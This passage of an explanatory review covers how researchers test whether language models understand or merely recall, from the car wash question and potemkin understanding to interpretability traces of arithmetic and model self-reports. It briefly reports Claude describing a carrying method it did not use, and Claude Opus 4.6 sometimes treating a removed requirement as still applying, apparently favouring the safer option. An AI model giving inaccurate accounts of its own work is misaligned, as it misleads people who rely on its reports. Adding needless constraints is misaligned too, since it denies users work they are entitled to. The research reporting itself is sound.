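| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

For a destination 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B made "walk" about 130 times as probable as "drive" when the trip was to the car wash, and about 4,400 times as probable when it was for coffee. The purpose of the trip made a difference, but not enough to change the answer. In all seven models, the score fell with distance in much the same way for both trips (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), and changing the trip from coffee to the car wash mostly lowered it by a roughly constant amount.

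This supports the claim about a familiar pattern, with one correction. The short distance counted for more than the reason for the trip, but the models didn't apply a fixed rule that ignored the car. The six models that failed the car wash question made the same mistake with a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away. Across all three errands, they preferred driving in only 9 of 108 prompts.

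GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" for the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that it was right only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. The falling score doesn't prove that, since anyone would be surer of driving to a car wash 50 kilometres away. The tyre shop is better evidence, because there the model preferred walking at 10 metres.

### Removing the need for the car

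A model that always recommends driving will also pass the car wash question. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the answer. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, makes an object light enough to carry. They define selectivity as

S = p(required option, when it is needed) − p(the same option, when it isn't).

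A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0. In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times. The last column of the table covers only the 16 questions like the car wash one, where something has to be at the destination.

| | Correct: requirement applies | Correct: requirement removed | Correct: car wash type, requirement applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 96% |
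| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 77% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 28% |
| People | 96% | 90% | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 18 per cent of trials it acted as though one still applied after the edit had removed it. Some of its right answers may therefore reflect a preference for the safer option. GPT-5.4 chose correctly less than half the time on questions like the car wash, and on other questions it often saw requirements that weren't there. The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only pairs on which most of the participants agreed.

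Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, says that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Letter counting fits that description better than these questions do. Telling four models to think step by step barely changed their selectivity. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks describes a case where reasoning made the answer worse. DeepSeek R1 worked out that the answer was "drive", then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk". This is only one example, but it resembles the search for a trick in riddles that no longer have one.

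### Problems full of numbers

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues offer a broader explanation. They argue that prominent details, especially numbers, draw models into a calculation before they check whether the plan can work. They open with the car wash example but test models on 1,145 other questions. Each includes something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among about six irrelevant numbers. To pass, a model must point out the problem and not go along with the plan.

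| Model | Avoided the trap | Never raised the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 49.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 59.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1% | 59.7% |
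| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% |

These scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. The researchers rewrote the questions until strong models got them wrong, and kept the ones that worked. They used four of the models in the table, including the top two, to help select the questions.

Models did worse on questions with more numbers, but those questions may have differed in other ways. Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by writing 19 scenarios in three versions each. Average accuracy rose from 70 to 76 to 84 per cent as the misleading cue became weaker.

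Wu, Xue and colleagues also returned to cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but helped anyway. When asked about the impossible step by itself, each model rejected it more than 90 per cent of the time. This suggests that the models had the knowledge and failed to act on it, much like Claude with the car wash. It is weaker evidence about the cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, because the researchers didn't retest those.

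### When the answer is online

Both questions have lost much of their value as tests because they became famous. Rabe and colleagues report that by November 2025 the leading models could count the *r*s in "strawberry" when asked directly, but small changes, such as misspelling the word with an extra *r*, could still produce a wrong answer. These examples were picked by hand, so they don't show how common the errors were. The researchers also present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself.

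Marina Danilevsky, another scientist in the IBM article, thinks the same has happened to the car wash question: "Because it's on Reddit, you can't use those examples anymore". She gives no measurements, but a right answer is harder to interpret than it was in February. A model may now recall "drive" from one of the many discussions of the question. It may also recall an explanation, as GPT-4 may have done with Cheryl's birthday puzzle. A wrong answer is still a mistake, so the question's fame mainly makes right answers less informative.

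Claude Opus 4.6's ten right answers in February are therefore better evidence than the same score would be today. Wunderlich's test appeared four days after the original post, too soon for the model to have learned the answer from the publicity. Testing a newer model requires a question that can't have been in its training data. The table shows how two variants distinguish between the possible explanations for a right answer.

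| Question | Right answer | Recalls the famous answer, or always says "drive" | Follows the short distance | Considers the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the car, 50 m | Drive | Drive | Walk | Drive |
| Have new tyres fitted, 80 m | Drive | Drive | Walk | Drive |
| Buy a gift card at the car wash, 50 m | Walk | Drive | Walk | Walk |

A model that has memorised only the exact car wash question and otherwise goes by distance will fail the tyre question. One that has learned to say "drive" whenever a car wash comes up will fail the gift card question. A tester needs both questions because a model using either shortcut can still pass one of them.

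In the July results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the new questions of the car wash type right, which they can't have done by recalling one viral answer. But when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the ten models chose "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are newer, but their scores come from the impossible tasks, a different and deliberately difficult test. All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

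Writing new variants of this kind takes more work than writing new sums or inventing words, because people have to check that each errand has one sensible answer and that a small edit reverses it. Li and colleagues started with 141 candidate scenarios to get 100 pairs, and discarded some because people disagreed about the answer.

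## Defining a rhyme scheme and using it

In some of its answers about the car wash, Claude acknowledged that the car had to be there but still recommended walking. Models can also state a general rule correctly and then break it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Researchers asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem about a cat, with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does. GPT-4o chose "soft", but when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered that it does not.

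The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They believe no person would give this combination of answers.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

No exam can ask about every possible poem, but Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

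They put this into mathematical form. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct, and F_h is the set of all the interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that, for every f in F_h,

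if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, a person who gets everything in S right must have the correct interpretation.

Suppose everyone who misreads "ABAB" thinks either that neighbouring lines should rhyme or that all four lines should. The table shows which poems count as ABAB under each reading.

| Line endings | Correct reading | Neighbouring lines rhyme | All four lines rhyme | Only lines two and four have to rhyme |
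|---|---|---|---|---|
| out, frost, about, lost | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| out, frost, soft, lost | No | No | No | Yes |

For these people, the first poem is a keystone set by itself, because only those with the correct reading accept it. But a model with the reading in the last column would accept both poems. If some people also had that reading, the exam would need both poems.

A model has potemkin understanding if it gets a whole keystone set right but its interpretation differs from f\*. An exam designed for people is therefore valid for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, is the same as F_h. (It would be enough for F_l to contain nothing outside F_h.)

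### Thirty-two concepts

To measure how often this happens, the researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models each defined every concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct.

The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks. In the classification task, they decided whether something was an example of the concept. The material included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics students and 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting. In the generation task, they wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed an example so that it fitted the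 concept or no longer did, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong, counting only the concepts it defined correctly. For classification, the researchers double this share. A model that guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions gets about half of them wrong, so doubling gives it a rate of 1. Across all the models, 27.5 per cent of the classifications were wrong:

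potemkin rate = 2 × 0.275 = 0.55.

There is a reasonable argument for doubling the error rate. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets (1 − *k*)/2 of them wrong, and doubling that gives 1 − *k*, the share it didn't know. But a reader who takes 0.55 for an error rate will think the models were usually wrong, when they were right almost three times out of four. Generation and editing have no such chance level, so the researchers did not double those error rates, and halving them would be a mistake. The table gives plain error rates for all three tasks.

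| Model | Classification: published rate | Classification: wrong | Generation: wrong | Editing: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
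| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The averages hide large differences between subjects. Gemini and Qwen failed every time they had to construct a game, but no model failed on more than 27 per cent of the psychological biases it had to illustrate. In classification, however, DeepSeek-R1 got 9 per cent of the games and 41 per cent of the Reddit posts wrong. The correct answers for the posts were the majority opinions of three psychologists. Whether a stranger online is catastrophising is partly a matter of judgement, so some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements.

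The generation figures are also rough. Each model wrote only one example per concept, which leaves a margin of error of about 18 points in either direction.

### Whether a model accepts its own examples

A model might fail these tasks because it has a wrong but consistent idea of the concept, like the person with the eight-syllable line. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether that text was an example of the concept.

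GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30 per cent. (The published scores, 0.64 and 0.61, are again double these rates.) The average was 11 per cent, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, contradicted themselves only about 2 per cent of the time.

The researchers conclude that the failures come from incoherent ideas as well as wrong ones. Incoherence fits GPT-4o's results, but it can't be the main explanation for DeepSeek-R1, which almost never contradicted itself and still got more than half of its edits wrong. A model that offers two words as a near rhyme and later accepts them counts as coherent on this test, even if the words sound nothing alike.

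A second automatic test starts from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. After answering a question correctly, a model writes related questions, answers them and grades its answers. In one example, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. That answer is right, since their closest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents, but Claude marked it wrong.

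The models also had to write subtly wrong answers and grade those. Overall, their grades disagreed with what they had meant to write 31 per cent of the time, which the paper reports as 0.62 on a scale where guessing scores 1. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because it misses cases where a model makes a mistake and then approves it. But the test also penalises leniency. A model that marked everything correct would miss every deliberate error and score 1, however well it understood the concepts. Writing a subtle but real error is also a separate skill, and a model that fails at it may be right to mark its answer correct.

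### People who know the definition

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about people. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, which is one reason exams ask for more than definitions. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) applies his distinction to models playing games in which sellers in different locations compete. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30 per cent of cases but acted on it correctly only once in 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and under one of five conditions it acted correctly as often as it described the correct strategy, about 26 per cent of the time.

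Mancoridis and colleagues partly address the objection by making the keystone harder. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it correctly answered ten further questions about using it. When the keystone was only a correct definition, the average share of concepts understood was 0.19. When it also included four correct classifications, the share rose to 0.40. They call this gain modest, but their standard is strict. A model with an 85 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would answer all ten correctly only about 20 per cent of the time (0.85^10).

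The researchers picked out failures that they thought people would avoid, but they didn't test people on the tasks. GPT-4o, for example, correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but couldn't give a possible length for the missing side when the other two were 7 and 2. Any number between 5 and 9 would work, and most people who know the rule could find one.

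Other questions were much less trivial. One type asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Many people who can define Pareto optimality would struggle to build the table, because the extra conditions and the arithmetic add task demands.

Rhyme has a task demand of its own, because models read text as tokens, which don't correspond well to syllables or stress. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) found that language models working alone were at best 54 per cent accurate at checking Modern Greek rhymes, compared with 100 per cent when a program applied the rules of pronunciation. Finding a rhyme can also be hard. In *P-CoT* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 per cent at rhyming common words and 38 per cent at rhyming rare ones.

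GPT-4o may therefore have had trouble finding a word that rhymed and suited the poem. "Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", which end the wrong lines. But "out" is a common word with many rhymes, and the model could identify its own answer, "soft", as not rhyming with it.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) offers a different account of such gaps. When someone explains an idea well, we usually infer that they can also apply it, and this works because people's abilities tend to go together. In a language model, Queloz and Beckmann argue, many mechanisms of varying quality contribute to each answer, and the others can override a sound one. They see this as a distinct form of understanding and not necessarily a defect. On this view, GPT-4o may have had a working grasp of rhyme that didn't control its choice of word. That is plausible, but we can't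 confirm it from the three answers, because it is a claim about the model's internal workings.

Even without the doubling and the game theory, the models got between 20 and 33 per cent of the yes-or-no questions wrong for literary techniques they had defined correctly. A correct definition from one of these models was therefore poor evidence that it could use the concept reliably. The argument about keystones depends on whether people would do much better and whether they would make different kinds of mistakes, but neither has been tested.

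### Grid puzzles in 2026

Newer models still sometimes reject their own examples. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on concepts from five benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with themselves averaged 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for invalid ones. For yes-or-no questions, that means they contradicted themselves about 5.5 per cent of the time on valid examples and 16.5 per cent on invalid ones. These average 11 per cent, the same as in the earlier study, though the concepts were different.

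In another test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was the right answer, then solve it. Agreement averaged only 0.40. Consistency did not guarantee accuracy. In a comparison using medical errors that physicians had confirmed, the more consistent models tended to repeat more of the errors.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applies the original design to ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* adds five tests of the same rule: writing a program for it, judging whether five new pairs follow it, making a new pair, repairing a faulty pair, and working backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

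Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88 per cent of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 38 per cent. For MiniMax M2.5, the figures were 73 and 21 per cent. Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest ordinary puzzles, 63 per cent, but passed all five extra tests on 39 per cent, nearly the same as Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the extra tests, passing all five on 58 per cent.

Part of this drop occurs because the model has to pass five tests instead of one. A model with an 85 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time (0.85^5) if the results were independent. The researchers therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and tested it again. It failed at least once 25.5 per cent of the time when given the five different tests once each, and 20.2 per cent of the time when given one kind of test five times. Using a rule in different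 ways exposed extra failures, but most of the effect came from the model being unreliable even on the same task.

Beger and colleagues also checked whether the models were consistently applying a slightly different rule of their own. They looked at cases where a model's program had passed the puzzle's own examples but the model's answer to another test was wrong. The program's output matched the wrong answer in only 21 per cent of these cases. The figure is low partly because a fully correct program could never match a wrong answer, but it still means that a consistent misreading can explain only a minority of these errors.

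On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tests more than 8 per cent of the time. Writing the program was the hardest test for every model, with success rates between 6 and 25 per cent, but in the 2025 study defining the concept was the easy part. The standards differ, because a program has to work on many grids while a definition of a haiku only has to satisfy a reader. But a model can also recite definitions of haikus and ABAB rhymes from textbooks and websites, whereas nobody had published the rules of the new puzzles. To make a definition count as evidence, a tester could show a model a few poems in an invented verse form, ask it to state the rule, and then ask for another poem that follows it.

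## How a model adds, traced from the inside

Levesque's Book A, which lists every total, and his Book B, which gives a method and a small digit table, produce the same answers. Book A would be too large to exist if it covered long lists of numbers, but a language model has room to store all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. If a model did store them, no question within that range would reveal it, because the table would answer every one correctly. To find out how a model gets 36 + 59, researchers have to look at the calculation inside it.

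### Reading activity and changing it

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. The layers contain thousands of units called neurons. A neuron combines its inputs into a single number, its activation, and passes it on. At the end, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

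A researcher can record a neuron's activation while the model answers thousands of sums, and look for a pattern. If a neuron is active whenever the answer lies between 150 and 180, it may help to produce those answers, or its activation may be a by-product that no later layer uses. To find out which, the researcher has to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

One way to test whether a component matters to the answer is ablation, which sets its activation to zero or to its usual average. Another is activation patching, which replaces the activation with its value on a different question. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a model the prompt "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, but replaced one component's activation with its value on "21 + 17 =". If 38 becomes more probable and 158 less so, that component matters to the answer.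 Wessel used the same idea in the work on letter strings, copying outputs between runs.

### Networks that memorise first

The clearest results come from networks much smaller than a language model, trained only on arithmetic. The usual task is modular addition, which works like a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, 70 + 60 equals 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of a table of such calculations and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. In one run, on division with 97 numbers, a network learned its half of the table almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. It did very poorly on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to master it. The researchers called this late improvement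 "grokking". With a more complicated formula, the networks only memorised their examples, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned when it grokked. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 112. The network ended up placing the numbers on a circle and adding them by rotation:

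1. It turns each number into an angle.
2. It combines the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by how closely a turn back through *c*'s angle returns to the starting point.

For the sum of *a* and *b*, the score is approximately a weighted version of

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over a few values of *k*. Each *k* is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap round the circle. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows why one would not be enough, with 70 + 60 as the example and the five values weighted equally.

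| Possible answer | Score with k = 14 only | Score with all five |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.4 |

When *k* is 14, eight steps go almost exactly once round the circle, so 25 lands next to 17. The two numbers are also fairly close when *k* is 41 or 42. But they are well apart when *k* is 52 and almost opposite when it is 35, which keeps the total for 25 far below 5. The network did no better than chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the contributions of all five values of *k* from its output, and slightly better than before when they removed everything else instead.

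In the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the sums. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the circle method but hardly improved on new sums. Its performance on new sums jumped only in the last phase, as the memorised answers faded.

The jump is therefore a late sign of the change. To find an earlier one, the researchers removed the five values of *k* and retested the network on the sums it had trained on. A network that has memorised those sums should do almost as well as before, because its stored answers don't depend on those values. During the second phase, the removal worsened the results more and more, so the network was already relying on the circle for sums it had once memorised. Training penalised large weights, and the circle method can work with smaller weights than memorised answers require. Without that penalty or something similar, the network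 never grokked.

A tester who tried new sums at pass 9,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised. That would have been true of the network's answers, but most of the general method was already in place. The method is general only for this clock. The network has no symbol for any number above 112, whereas one extra page would extend Book B to longer lists.

### A bag of heuristics

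Nikankin and colleagues asked whether language models trained on ordinary text also add by a single method of this kind. They studied four open models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, which reads any number up to 1,000 as one token. A small set of components accounted for 96 per cent of Llama's performance on short calculations. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's total, were enough.

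Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active for subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and made every answer in that range more likely. Others responded when the first number was even. No single rule picks out 158, but several together can. As an illustration, "between 150 and 180" leaves 31 possible answers, "ends in 8" reduces them to 158, 168 and 178, and "between 140 and 165" leaves only 158.

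Nikankin and colleagues checked this by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on the calculations that the rule applied to, and by less on the others. The drop wasn't larger because the remaining rules still supported the right answer. In another model, Pythia 6.9B, accuracy fell close to zero when they switched off 25 neurons per layer whose rules fitted the particular calculation.

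The researchers concluded that the models used "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb. Pythia's developers had published copies of the model from different stages of training, and the rules already accounted for most of the accuracy of the earliest copy that could add well. Unlike the small networks, Pythia showed no sign of an earlier mechanism that the rules had replaced.

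This account may make the models seem more orderly than they are. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of rule themselves, and counted a neuron as following a rule if its behaviour overlapped with the rule by more than 60 per cent. They also warn that models that process numbers one digit at a time may add differently.

### Two paths to 95

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the main account, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) details the method. Single neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable stand-in for part of the model, with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something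 recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6". The researchers charted which features influenced which others, then tested the chart by altering activity in Claude itself.

The calculation runs along parallel paths. Leaving out one of intermediate precision, it goes like this:

1. Some features pick out the exact last digits, 6 and 9, while others register the approximate size of each number.
2. On the rough path, a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates one for a total near 92.
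3. On the last-digit path, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for a total ending in 5.
4. Later features combine the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The nearest alternatives, 85 and 105, are further from 92. In general, a correct last digit determines the answer if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total. The model doesn't need a separate carrying step because the rough path estimates the whole total, which already includes the carried ten.

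When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. The two paths therefore seem largely separate.

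The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. This is better evidence of calculation than a correct answer to the sum, because a memorised sentence such as "36 + 59 = 95" would not help Claude complete a citation.

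Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. The stand-in may also work differently from the original model. But for addition, the same kinds of feature appeared across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they broadly match the rules that Nikankin and colleagues had found in other models by a different method.

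### Claude's own account

The researchers also asked Claude for the sum in one word, and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The researchers traced how Claude had produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same paths as before. The reply correctly describes the school method, but the only step of that method Claude had used was looking up 6 + 9.

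Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because Claude learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights, which gave it no description of the resulting method. Claude got the right answer but described a method it had not used, whereas GPT-4o had stated the rule for a rhyme scheme and then broken it.

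Some written working can still be useful as evidence. Claude had to give its answer before explaining it, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. When a model writes out the columns first, they become part of its input, and the final answer may well depend on them.

### Stored or computed

Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a "lookup table" feature. Claude has in effect memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have, and Book B relies on the same kind of table. The trace therefore doesn't simply settle whether Claude stores or computes its sums, but it does show that Claude stores entries for pairs of final digits. An entry for the endings 6 and 9, in either order, is useful for 200 of the 10,000 sums, while a stored answer to 36 + 59 would be useful for only one, or two if the order doesn't matter.

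Such a network needs some intermediate step, like these table entries, between the two numbers and their sum. A feature adds up a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to respond to every pair of numbers that makes 5 and no others. Both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would have to pass the threshold. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them would pass as well, although neither makes 5.

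The word "table" can also be misleading. In a post about how models recall facts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that any neuron with a finite set of inputs is a lookup table, because someone could list its output for each one. This is true even of networks that generalise well, so it is more useful to ask whether a shorter description also fits. For Claude's feature, "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" replaces a list of 200 sums. For facts such as which team each athlete plays for, no description is shorter than the list, since knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help with anyone else's. English plurals are in between, because adding *s* usually works but "children" has to be memorised.

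By that standard, Claude works out 36 + 59 from small memorised parts. A rough estimate and a last digit are not enough to work out a twenty-digit sum, so a model that gets such sums right must also use another method.

### A direction for reasoning

Tracing one sum takes a lot of work, so it would be useful to have a single measurement that shows whether a model is reasoning or recalling. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, claim to have found such a measurement in four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

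They recorded each model's internal activity just before it answered questions that call for reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that call for memory, such as the capital of the United States. At a given layer, this activity is a list of thousands of numbers, which they averaged over each group:

r = average for reasoning questions − average for memory questions.

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activity. A boundary along r separated the two groups of questions across several subjects and in both English and Chinese. Programming tasks, which need both knowledge and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

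Hong and colleagues then changed the activity by adding a multiple of r. Pushing Llama 3 8B towards reasoning raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 49 to 53.1 per cent. Mistral 7B gained only about one point. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered their scores more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in the problems, than on the originals. The researchers take this as a sign that the models answered some of the original problems from memory.

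That comparison is the most interesting part because the two sets contain the same types of problem. The direction is harder to interpret because it is based on the kind of question, not on how a model answered. GPT-4o sorted many of the questions into the two groups, and the rest were grouped by dataset. But a model can recall the answer to a famous sum or work out a fact it doesn't remember, so the direction may partly reflect whether a question looks like mathematics.

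*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) tested this possibility on a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions chosen to be similar in length. A single internal direction separated the two groups with 99.75 per cent accuracy, but a program that looked only at which words the questions contained reached 96 per cent.

Nabi also examined a version of the model after further training on maths problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. A newly calculated direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but its similarity to the old one averaged 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A detector built before such training may therefore stop working afterwards, even though the two kinds of question can still be separated inside the model.

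Nabi's study covered one model and didn't alter its activity, so it doesn't refute the steering results. Hong and colleagues used more varied questions, which might be harder to separate by word counts alone. A fairer test would keep the type of question the same and vary only whether the model had memorised the answer. Xie and colleagues came close to this with knights and knaves puzzles. They found that a model's internal activity only moderately predicted which puzzles it would still solve in altered form.

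### One method or two

Researchers can trace a network's computation completely and still disagree about what to call the method. After Nanda and colleagues published the circle method, other researchers found networks that handled the circle differently. A "clock" network adds the two angles, while a "pizza" network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The later researchers counted these as two methods and found networks that used both at once.

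McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one method. Each value of *k* narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the groups overlap most strongly at the right answer. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

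The disagreement is about how much detail a description should include, and so is the question of whether Claude adds as people do. More measurements wouldn't settle either. Claude takes the numbers apart, works on the pieces and puts the results together, which is all that Levesque required. But it doesn't carry, so it isn't using the method taught in school.

Most testers can't look inside a commercial model. Nikankin, Hong and Nabi all used models with public weights, and the work on Claude came from the company that owns it. Testers without such access must rely on the model's answers, including its answers to questions about itself.

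## Asking a model about its own next word

Claude gave a wrong account of how it added 36 and 59, but the account sounded natural because many people have explained column addition in writing. People have also written at length about their thoughts, moods and creative work, so a model can describe an inner life by imitating that writing.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. Gemini described six steps and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, point out that later training can further distort what models say about themselves, because human raters may reward a model for claiming feelings or for denying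 them. A model's statement that it is or isn't in pain is therefore little evidence either way.

A trivial question about the model's own output avoids much of this. Suppose a tester asks a model for the second letter of the reply it would give if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If its reply would be "Fuji", the right answer is *u*. No text contains that fact about the model, and the tester can check the answer by giving the model the prompt separately. The test needs a prompt that different models continue differently. Any model that can multiply can work out that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6, so getting that right shows no self-knowledge.

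### Predicting its own replies

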